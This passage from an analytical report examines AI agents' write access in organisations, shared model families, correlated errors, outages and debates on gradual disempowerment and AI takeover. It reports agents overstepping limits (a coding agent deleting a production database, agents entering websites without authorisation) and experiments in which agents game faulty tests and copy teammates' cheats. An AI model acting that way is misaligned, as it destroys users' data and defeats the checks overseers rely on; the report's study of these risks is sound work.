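In another survey from October, reported in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026), 77% said their organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. A company could count towards both this figure and Illumio's 70% if it lets an agent answer routine support tickets but hesitates to let it reconfigure a network.

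Revoking access has received less attention. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 senior security executives by a company that sells identity software, finds that 26% could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes and 55% within hours. Only 47% were confident that they could identify all the agents in their environment. A company's estimate of how fast it can revoke an agent's access is hard to trust if it doesn't know which agents it has.

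### Evidence from builders and from traffic

People who build agents describe more cautiously designed systems than the security surveys do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, and focuses on the 86 practitioners whose systems were in production or in pilots. Of the 60 who answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% reported at most ten and 47% reported fewer than five.

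The interviewed teams limit agents' write access in different ways. One team's operations agent can read the live system and write bug reports, but only engineers can make changes. Other teams let agents write but test the results in a sandbox before anything reaches production. Some give an agent the same permissions as its user.

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, so companies may since have loosened these limits. They drew many participants from their own professional networks and warn against treating the percentages as estimates for all agents. Several companies that sell agents, including Amazon, Google and SAP, supported the research with gifts. Limiting an agent's steps also doesn't prevent all damage, since the agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a single command.

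Traffic records don't depend on what respondents believe, but they have other limits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls by the company's business customers. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

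Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The share of calls with human involvement was 87% in the simplest tasks and 67% in the most complex, where mistakes may be harder to spot. About 8,000 actions in the sample (0.8%) were irreversible, though some may have been part of tests rather than real work.

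The irreversible share doesn't measure write access, because people can reverse many of the changes an agent makes. Software engineering accounts for nearly half the calls, and a long coding session adds many more calls than issuing a single refund. The figures describe what agents built on one company's models did and may not hold for other developers' models.

### The permissions that workers leave unused

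Oso, which sells software for controlling agents' permissions, and Cyera, a data security company, examined records of how workers used their access. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, or about 1,500 per worker. Workers used 4% of these permissions over 90 days.

A permission here is one action on one type of record, such as editing invoices. An employee who can edit 1,000 invoices and edits only one counts as having fully used that permission. This method raises the measured use, yet the figure was still only 4%. Oso measured access to individual records separately and found that workers touched 9% of the sensitive data they could reach. It also found that 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data.

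Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that 13% of the workforce can reach regulated data, such as health records, and that 31% can modify or delete "it". The number of people who can change the data cannot exceed the number who can reach it, so the 31% probably refers to "sensitive data", the broader term Oso uses.

Cyera also reports that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers take any action, and that these active workers use 17% of their permissions. Multiplying the two gives 0.7%, well below the 4% of permissions used overall. The figures could be consistent if a few heavily used applications raise the overall share, or if active workers hold more permissions than inactive ones.

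The study's main limitation is that it measured people, not agents. Oso and Cyera argue that an agent with an employee's account will use the other 96%. Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) predicts that agents "will exercise every capability available to them", but the data contains no evidence for this. PocketOS shows that an agent can use a permission its owner had never noticed, but an agent that only updates prices has no reason to export the payroll.

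In the Alliance's survey, 31% of respondents had agents working under a human identity, and 23% said the requesting person's permissions typically determine the agent's access. These figures do not support Oso's further claim that most companies have agents inherit human permissions by default. The unused permissions matter much more when an agent inherits a person's access than when it has its own narrow role.

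Some unused permissions are still needed. An accountant may need permission to close the books only in January, and an engineer may go a year without restoring a backup. A 90-day record could count both as unused. Cyera's claim that companies could revoke unused access "without anyone noticing" is therefore too strong.

The sample comes from companies that already invest in access and data security. Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, concludes that the gap at an average company is "almost certainly worse", which is plausible but cannot be tested with this sample.

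Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) finds that in 18% of organisations, Amazon's AI services can take on cloud roles with seriously excessive permissions. The figure covers one cloud provider and measures only potential access, because a role can be available without being used.

### Which figures can bear weight

The Index's counts are reliable for what vendors had documented by the end of 2025. They show that updating customer records and running without supervision were standard features on several major platforms, but they cannot show how many customers used those features.

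Survey respondents' answers about their own set-up deserve more trust than their opinions about agents in general. Security professionals have little reason to invent embarrassing admissions, such as that agents share accounts or borrow a colleague's identity. In Okta's survey, 21% of organisations used shared credentials or broad service accounts to govern agents' access. The Alliance's figure for shared accounts was 43%. The questions differ too much for the figures to be combined, but both indicate that a substantial minority of organisations give agents accounts that are hard to trace or too broad.

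The 85%, 70% and 74% figures depend too much on their wording to measure standing write access. The best available indication is Illumio's finding that at least a quarter of respondents allow AI to act autonomously in production, but this doesn't show which systems the AI can change or whether its permission is lasting.

The Oso and Cyera data is strong evidence that companies give people far more access than they use. Researchers could apply the same method to agents' own accounts, counting what each account may change and what it does change, and recording when someone last reviewed it. Microsoft and Salesforce run systems that hold many of these records, but neither has published such a count.

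## One model family inside many organisations

Each organisation decides what its agents may change, but most choose from the same few models. Nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. A model family is the set of models, of successive versions and different sizes, that one developer sells under one name. A fault in one family could affect many otherwise unconnected organisations.

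### How a model reaches a deployer

An organisation can buy access to a model directly from its developer, as US agencies do under the OneGov agreements. It can rent the model from a cloud provider, along with servers. Microsoft's Azure sells OpenAI's models this way, and the Defense Department used Claude through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Or it can buy another company's product with the model inside. Salesforce (2025) announced that Agentforce customers would be able to choose an OpenAI model as the default for their agents.

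Anthropic trained Claude, Cursor built it into a coding agent, and PocketOS ran that agent on a machine that held the Railway token. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor had issued the token, which let the agent delete the database.

Some deployers do not choose the model their agents use. HubSpot's Breeze supports only OpenAI's models, so a shop whose Breeze agent edits customer records depends on OpenAI, even if it has never dealt with the company.

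### Which families businesses use

The most recent figures come from Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending and can see what its customers pay for. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports its October results. The sample covers more than 85,000 US businesses, and a business counts as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

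Investors have published other estimates. The venture capital firm a16z, which has a stake in OpenAI, polled 100 executives at large companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The firm's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* compares the results with a panel run by the data company Yipit. heise online's *Changing of the guard* reports an older study by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

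| Source | What it counts | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, October 2026 | US businesses that paid the developer | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| a16z | 100 large companies, models in production | 44% | 78% |
| Yipit, cited by a16z | About 1,000 mid-sized and large companies | About 55% | About 85% |
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Share of business use of models | 32% | 25% |

Each investor's study ranked its own portfolio company first, but the results may still be right. Yipit's panel also has OpenAI well ahead among larger companies, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in Ramp's data only in spring 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). The best available figure for Google is a forecast from the a16z survey, in which executives expected 18% of their 2026 model spending to go to Google, 18% to Anthropic and 53% to OpenAI.

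Many businesses use more than one model family. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for some AI product. The shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of the businesses, or half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both.

A count of customers is a poor measure of how much agents do, because a business with one subscription counts as much as a business with thousands of agents. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. The median firm spends $16.32 per employee a month on AI, which might cover a chat account but not an agent that works all day. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer support's share has grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%.

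Ramp's figures probably also miss indirect use, since a company that gets Claude only through Cursor or its cloud provider may not appear as an Anthropic customer. In coding, Claude Code is more dominant than any of these figures suggest, accounting for 83% of the marked agent work on public GitHub.

### What copies of a model share

Training a model produces a large file of numbers, called weights. A developer runs many copies of that file on its servers, and every customer of the same model uses the same weights. The copies therefore have the same weaknesses. If hidden text on a web page can trick one copy into issuing a refund, it can probably trick another copy with similar tools.

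Copies of a model on the same service also share updates and outages. On 30 October 2026, a model provider that Salesforce (2026) does not name changed how it routed requests, and some Agentforce agents stopped getting answers until the provider reversed the change. Customers who hold their own copy, as the Defense Department did with Claude, avoid these shared updates and outages.

The copies do not share credentials, data, memory or instructions, so access granted to one does not extend to the others. The garden-tool shop's pricing agent has an account on one e-commerce platform, but a copy of the same model in a hospital cannot use that account and has no information about the shop. Each harness sends the model only text that its own organisation supplies, and the model retains nothing afterwards unless the harness stores it.

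For many agents to do the same harmful thing, something would have to reach all of them at about the same time, such as a misleading line in a popular software package or an update that makes the model more likely to delete files. The agents would also need permission to do it, and their approval gates would have to fail to stop it.

To act together, the copies would also need a way to exchange messages, or a signal that each would recognise, and a common aim that persisted across separate sessions. There is some evidence that models can come to behave alike without a leader. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites one study in which interacting models settled on shared conventions. In another, models kept making similar choices in a game that rewarded them for differing, whereas people learned to differ. But the models in these studies were interacting, and copies in separate companies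 normally have no contact, so the studies are better evidence that copies will behave alike than that they will cooperate.

If a vendor stores its customers' access tokens, one party can have access to many organisations. The thieves who broke into Drift could use the tokens of hundreds of companies. This danger comes from storing the tokens together, and it would be the same if every customer's chatbot ran on a different model.

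### Two hundred organisations with a 1% risk

Suppose 200 organisations each run an agent that has a 1% chance per year of making a harmful error. The expected number of errors is 200 × 0.01, or 2 a year, whether or not the errors are connected.

The spread around that average depends on whether the errors are independent. If they are, the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 1.4. Most years bring between zero and four errors, and a year with ten or more would occur about once in 25,000 years. If the errors all happen together, the standard deviation is 200 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 20. There are no errors in 99 years out of 100, and all 200 organisations are hit in the other year.

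Real cases would fall somewhere in between. Part of each organisation's risk might come from a shared cause, such as a bad model update, and the rest from its own circumstances.

| Share of the risk from a common cause | Expected errors a year | Standard deviation | Chance of a year with no errors | Chance that all 200 err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.4 | 13% | Practically zero |
| A tenth | 2 | 6.4 | 16% | 0.1% |
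| Half | 2 | 14.1 | 36% | 0.5% |
| All | 2 | 19.9 | 99% | 1% |

A small common cause makes a large difference but is hard to detect from experience. If such a cause accounts for a tenth of the risk, 999 years in 1,000 look almost exactly like years of independent errors, so an insurer would learn very little from ten years without a widespread failure.

Two failures a year are also easier to absorb than 200 at once. When one shop's checkout fails, its customers can go elsewhere and an outside specialist can help with the repair. Both are harder if every shop has the same problem at the same time. But the developer might then be able to repair all of them with a single correction.

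### Do models make the same mistakes?

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled this concern mathematically in 2021, under the name algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared algorithm can look like the best choice for each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off, because the errors coincide.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to find out how often they make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a harder set, the rate was 42%, against 13% for guessing.

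Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about two to seven percentage points after the researchers controlled for other features. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random.

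*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors (0 means unrelated, 1 means identical), using small models and questions with two possible answers. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of about 0.7, ten copies provide as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more copies hardly helps. The paper traced much of the effect to the training stage that teaches a model which answers people prefer. In one model, that stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

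Using 0.68 in the worked example would overstate the risk, giving a standard deviation of about 16. The copies all answered the same questions, many about common misconceptions, whereas agents in 200 organisations mostly do different jobs under different instructions. Begin and colleagues reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 through instructions alone, by giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert.

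Larger models from different developers also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of this correlation comes from the way error is measured. All three forecasts are compared with the same outcome, so a surprising event makes every cautious forecaster wrong in the same direction.

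Question difficulty causes a similar problem. Two models that get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong will agree more than their average scores predict, even if they have nothing in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) adjusted for difficulty, and most of the excess agreement disappeared. But the paper had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that every model shares looks like a hard question. The correlation almost vanished when the paper compared only OpenAI's models, and returned as models from other developers were added.

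When several organisations fail at once, the cause may be a hard task or a shared blind spot. The distinction doesn't change how many organisations failed, but it matters for the remedy, because a different model family would probably fail at a hard task too.

Agents can also create shared weaknesses without making a mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), which discusses data science contests on Kaggle, finds that the choices developers make themselves remain varied, while those they leave to the model converge on common defaults. If coding agents at 200 organisations all pick the same good software library and someone later finds a flaw in it, all 200 have to fix it.

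### When a provider goes down

Outages are the best-documented way one model provider affects many deployers at once. On 10 June 2025, a worldwide OpenAI outage disrupted Zendesk's software, which organisations use to answer their customers. Applications that relied on OpenAI had errors and delays for just over 33 hours, from 7:14 UTC that day until 16:24 UTC the next, according to Zendesk (2025). Service had begun to improve by the first evening.

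Intercom sells a competing customer service agent called Fin. According to Intercom's *Fin AI Agent degraded performance* (2025), Fin had errors for 18 minutes that morning, and the company then switched it to another model provider. The notice does not name the provider that failed, but the times fall within OpenAI's outage.

A year later, on 19 June 2026, OpenAI delays disrupted Zendesk's AI agents again. Zendesk's *Service Incident June 19 2026* (2026) lists remedies that include exploring automatic switching and checking whether a fallback to OpenAI's models on Azure was set up correctly. That fallback would help if OpenAI's own servers failed, but the agents would still be running on the same model family, with the same weaknesses.

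On 25 July 2026, OpenAI's API, ChatGPT and Codex all had errors at once. It was the company's fourth incident in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). Seven GPT models became less available in GitHub Copilot, and GitHub told users to pick another model or let Copilot choose. GitHub closed the incident within half an hour, according to Pingoru (2026), a site that copies status notices.

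Anthropic had a similar failure on 29 September. Its *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) describes about an hour of errors across all four products, during which many users could not sign in or start new sessions.

How often this happens depends on what counts as an outage. The Next Web found about 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page over nine months, or 18 a month. Salesforce, which advertises automatic switching as a feature of Agentforce, puts model outages at one or two a quarter, or more. Many status-page incidents are minor. When Claude Fable 5 had problems in Copilot for four and a half hours on 16 July, an average of 1.4% of requests failed, with a peak of 31% (GitHub, *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance*, 2026).

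These outages show that many organisations depend on the same provider, but not that their agents would do the same harmful thing. During an outage, an agent's credentials remain valid but unused. The harm comes from work that stops, sometimes halfway. For example, an agent might send a refund but stop before recording it, and a colleague might then send it again.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

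Agents can also influence each other if they see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. Agents were told not to write code just to pass a test, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for instance by making its code return the wrong answer that the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one.

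Most of the experiments used one small OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. These are its results under several conditions:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record and a note that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

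Labelling a cheat as accepted had a large effect on whether agents copied it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest agent worked well if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After one warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted.

Cheating rates differed greatly between models, even within one family. When the record contained one accepted cheat, 96% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 58% of gpt-5.6-terra agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results do not show that one family is always safer.

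To test larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

These results apply most directly to a company whose agents work from a shared record, which agents in separate organisations do not normally have. The influence faded when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 39% for the new agents and 32% for agents that had first seen an empty record. Public code could carry a cheat from one company to another, but Vaid did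 not test that. All the tasks were programming problems with a single bad test, which may not resemble handling refunds or repairing servers.

Agents at separate organisations could start cheating for the same reason without any contact with each other. In one of the results, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading a single sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. If the maker of a popular harness included such a sentence in its standard instructions, agents at all of its customers might cheat more, and each company would see only its own cases.

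### Switching models and testing them

Concentration is less worrying if deployers can change models. Nine of the 30 products in the Index let users choose between providers, and Copilot and Fin show that switching can limit an outage to minutes. GitHub now reports model providers' failures separately from Copilot's own, because users can often avoid a provider's failure by choosing another model.

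Switching to another model family works best against a weakness that the replacement does not have. For example, seeing an accepted cheat made every OpenAI model that Vaid tested more likely to cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it. Switching helps less against errors that all the families share. In the experiments by Begin and colleagues, mixing models removed less than half of the correlation. The replacement also gets the same credentials and instructions, which the deployer may never have tested it with.

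Staufer and colleagues point out that having few models also has an advantage, because evaluators can concentrate on a handful of them. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a related argument about hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which is that if every firm uses one algorithm, its biases may be easier to find and remove than those that arise from many algorithms interacting. Raghavan, one of the two researchers who formalised the concern about monoculture in 2021, now considers it less of a problem than critics suppose.

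Hedden and Raghavan also observe that a shared algorithm doesn't change how many applicants go without a job if the number of jobs is fixed. Likewise, the average in the worked example stays at 2 however the errors are connected. Their argument applies less to the spread around that average, which is the main concern when agents can change live systems. They accept that several different algorithms contain more information than one equally good algorithm, and suggest combining them into a single system, though they are unsure whether that is practical.

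Testing a few models thoroughly would not cover everything their agents do, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, permissions and instructions. A test of gpt-5.6-luna working alone would have found a 7% rate of cheating and missed the 94% rate found when it was not working alone. Vaid recommends that evaluations of leading models let agents see other agents' graded work.

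## Whether granted access amounts to a lasting position

When a model provider failed in June 2025, Intercom moved its customer service agent to another company's model after 18 minutes of errors. A switch like that replaces the model but leaves the agent's accounts and permissions in place. Whether those accounts give AI a lasting position depends on whether institutions are able and willing to take them back.

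Two groups of writers disagree about whether granted access gives AI agents a lasting position. One expects institutions to hand over access, come to depend on AI and lose the ability to refuse it. The other sees access as an ordinary permission that organisations limit, extend slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and can revoke.

### Access that institutions hand over

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of the economy and the state without any AI system trying to take it. Institutions serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. They put more weight on a less visible reason, that institutions need people to function. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does their work, people lose some of that influence,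 even if every agent does exactly what its deployer asked.

The paper describes four pressures on companies to let this happen:

- **Competition.** A firm that insists on close human oversight is slower than a rival that does not.
- **Copying.** A person needs years to become an expert, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing.
- **Regulation.** Employers must follow rules on wages, safety and payroll taxes when they hire a person, and few such rules apply to an agent.
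- **Anticipatory disinvestment.** Firms stop training people for tasks they expect AI to take over, so fewer people can do those tasks later.

Governments face similar pressures from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution can rescue another. For example, if a government taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs, those people depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

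The garden-tool shop loses nothing on the day its pricing agent starts work, but on this argument it is harmed later, when rivals let their agents reprice every hour without approval. The shop then drops its 10% rule to keep up, and nobody it hires afterwards learns how to set a price.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an earlier version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected AI systems to gain influence at first by being useful and looking harmless. Eventually, society would be unable to recover if many automated systems failed together, and reducing its dependence on them might be very expensive. Leaders could then have authority only in name. Part of his account involves systems that seek influence for its own sake, and he wrote that he did not know how often training would produce them.

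In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky also expects people to do most of the work of spreading AI through the economy, because it is profitable. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

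Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AI copies cooperate against humanity. Even so, they must first acquire servers and property that people cannot shut down. Granted access is not a lasting position in his scenario, because people could still switch the machines off. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI systems do not need resources beyond human control, because institutions have their own reasons to keep them running.

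*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, sometimes without saying so. If progress stalled while agents still needed frequent human help, institutions would keep needing people.

### Access as an ordinary permission

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, comparable to electricity or the internet. They accept that its capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. In their view, people can let AI become more capable and still limit its power.

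Their proposed limits come mostly from ordinary engineering and include least privilege, regular audits, reversible actions, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They expect market forces to encourage such controls, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to fill the gaps.

They also expect organisations to move slowly where errors are costly. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. One newer tool, which the health software company Epic built to detect sepsis, seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Adoption can also look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative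 AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

The order of the deployments from 2024 to 2026 fits this view better than their speed does. AWS DevOps Agent began with read access, OpenTable's agent could not cancel a reservation, and Anthropic's examples from government include no agent that decides benefit claims. But in under nine months, AWS went from advising read-only access to letting the agent change customers' accounts. Agents' share of pull requests on GitHub rose from 17% to over 40% in six months. These figures do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades, which concerns economic effects, because those usually lag behind adoption. But they suggest that access can spread much faster than its economic effects.

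The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked only at the most cautious organisations. Its counterexample is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which posted violent and pro-Nazi messages for hours after an update in 2025. X briefly took Grok down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions. The group's larger objection is that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and make present limits irrelevant. Narayanan partly accepts this, saying in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that his and Kapoor's framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursively self-improving AI.

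In November 2025 the two sides jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which they agree that AI should not control critical systems autonomously. They disagree about whether institutions will in fact refrain from giving it that control. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor favor making society more resilient over restricting what companies may release, but concede that governments have been reluctant to fund resilience.

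### Whether deployers withdraw access after a failure

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of revoked access comes from self-driving cars. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. Cruise lost its licence and later shut down, while Waymo led the market. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the poor safety record helped cause Cruise's commercial failure. However, a licence is an unusually strong control because a regulator can revoke it even if the company wants to continue. Most of the agents described in earlier sections are not subject to an equivalent control.

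In the other cases, the response depended on what had gone wrong.

| What went wrong | What ended | What remained or came back |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro deleted a live environment at AWS | Changes to production without a second person's review | Kiro itself |
| A Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's database | Instant, permanent deletion through Railway's API | Agents' access to Railway, which became easier to set up five months later |
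| Klarna's assistant lowered the quality of service | Reliance on the assistant for some of the harder cases | The assistant, which later got more tasks |
| Thieves stole Drift's tokens | All of Drift's access, and then Drift | Salesloft's other products |
| The president ordered agencies to stop using Claude | Many civilian agencies' access, some of it the same day | A new government-wide agreement eight months later |

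When an agent made a mistake, the companies narrowed its access or added a check. Access was removed completely after a theft and after a political order, neither of which resulted from an agent's bad decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite the first three rows as support, since they recommend reviewing risky changes and making deletions reversible. Kulveit and colleagues could point out that none of the three companies gave up on agents. Christiano suggests that organisations that deal well with small failures may never experience a medium-sized one that makes them reconsider how much they depend on AI. That may be true, but it makes the argument hard to test, because a quick repair then counts as evidence for both sides.

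Public cases also leave out companies that quietly stopped using an agent. This may be common, since companies in Cequence's survey had paused or abandoned nearly a third of their pilots, often without removing the agents' credentials. Access can therefore last through neglect, even when nobody depends on it. Such an account is a security risk, but it gives the agent only a weak position, because anyone responsible who notices it can close it with almost no effort.

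Agents can also gain access without being granted it. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI agents entered an Australian Medicare data portal in June and the AI platform Hugging Face in July without permission. An inventory of granted access would not include these cases, and neither organisation had granted any permission that it could revoke.

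### Replacing a model and replacing an agent

Changing models is usually easy. *Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay by Narayanan and Akash Kapur, argues that the leading models perform so similarly that customers can treat them as interchangeable, and that routing software removes most of the remaining work of switching. *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper on competition in the AI industry, found that businesses were using several providers at once, probably because earlier technologies had locked them in. Ramp's payment data also shows many businesses paying both Anthropic and OpenAI.

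Easy switching weakens each developer's position but does not reduce what agents can change. The shop's "pricing-agent" account is like a job that successive employees fill. If the shop moves from Claude to GPT and later to Gemini, Anthropic and then OpenAI lose a customer, but an AI agent sets the prices throughout.

How much this matters depends on what "AI as a whole" means. Karnofsky argues that competition between AI companies offers little protection, because what matters is how many AI systems there are, and what resources they have, compared with people. His conclusion follows if the systems cooperate, as he assumes, but copies of a model in separate companies normally have no contact, and there is little evidence that they would act together. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only the weaker claim that institutions cannot do without AI labour, whoever supplies it.

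Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. A factory can change its electricity supplier, and any supplier can cut it off, but hardly any factory could now operate without power. Society can depend permanently on a normal technology even when each contract for it is revocable. The comparison is less reassuring for agents because, unlike electricity, they make decisions, such as which prices to change or which servers to restart.

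Removing an agent may be much harder than changing its model. *Up the Stack* lists what builds up around an agent over time: memory of past work, indexes of company documents, custom skills, and business processes that depend on the agent. Its most extreme example is the "digital worker", an agent that belongs to a team and learns how the organisation operates. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first such product from a major developer. They warn that it becomes an employee that "effectively cannot be fired" unless customers can move what it has learned to another product.

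This is a notable concession from an originator of the normal technology view, though it concerns dependence on a vendor more than loss of human control. The essay also gives reasons the dependence might not develop. Much of the relevant data sits in established systems such as Salesforce and SAP, where AI developers cannot easily reach it. Open standards may keep the software that coordinates agents simple enough to replace, and experienced buyers will demand a way out before they sign. BCG's *How CEOs Avoid AI Vendor Lock-In Risk* reports that chief executives increasingly ask whether they are committing too much to one platform too soon.

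*Up the Stack* does not measure what removal costs, and the order to stop using Claude is mainly evidence of how long removal takes. Some civilian agencies blocked a chat product within hours, while the Defense Department, which had Claude inside other products, allowed six months. Contractors did not publish what replacing it would cost.

Users can also resist a replacement because they are attached to the old model, even when switching is easy. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, users who liked its personality protested until the company brought it back, although they could have used a newer OpenAI model in the same app. Such attachment probably matters less for an agent that restarts servers, since engineers have little reason to care about its tone.

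### Whether staff can still do the work

An organisation can withdraw an agent's access only if something else can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect human skills to decline even before AI fully takes over a task, because firms and individuals won't invest in skills they think will become worthless. *Up the Stack* also predicts that people will lose skills they no longer practise, while they learn to operate one vendor's product.

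Narayanan and Kapoor think people will increasingly move to jobs that consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it has done it, much as factory workers came to supervise machines. They also cite research on truck drivers, who inspect their vehicles, secure loads and deal with customers as well as driving. Automating the driving would leave many of those tasks. But supervising can require the old skill. An engineer who has never rolled back a release may not recognise that an agent is about to roll back the wrong one.

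Klarna estimated that its assistant does the work of 853 employees. If that is right, replacing it with people would be expensive but possible, at least while experienced customer service staff are available to hire. Klarna has also roughly halved its headcount since 2022, so it would be rebuilding its customer service workforce as a much smaller organisation.

Operations work appears less dependent on agents. Microsoft credited each Azure SRE Agent in March 2026 with only about a tenth of one engineer's working month. At that level, engineers were still doing most of the work and presumably remembered how to do it. Microsoft's use of the agent has grown since, and some teams may rely on it much more than the average suggests.

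Software may be the hardest case to judge. A developer who merges an agent's code without reading it can still know how to program, but may not understand that code. If the company later bans coding agents, the developer has to maintain software that nobody on the team knows in detail. Withdrawing the agent's credentials does not remove this dependence, because it comes from work the agent has already done.

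Outages could provide better evidence. When OpenAI's failure disrupted Zendesk in June 2025, a researcher could have compared how many customers the affected companies helped before and during the disruption. Zendesk's notice reports errors and delays, but not how well people coped. The garden-tool shop could run its own test by switching off the agent for a week and setting 300 prices by hand.

### Whether approval gates are real checks

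The two views nearly agree about requiring approval for each action. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if a person must review every decision, automation loses most of its benefit, and that either the reviewer starts approving decisions without scrutiny or a less safe competitor wins. Kulveit and colleagues also consider strict oversight a competitive disadvantage.

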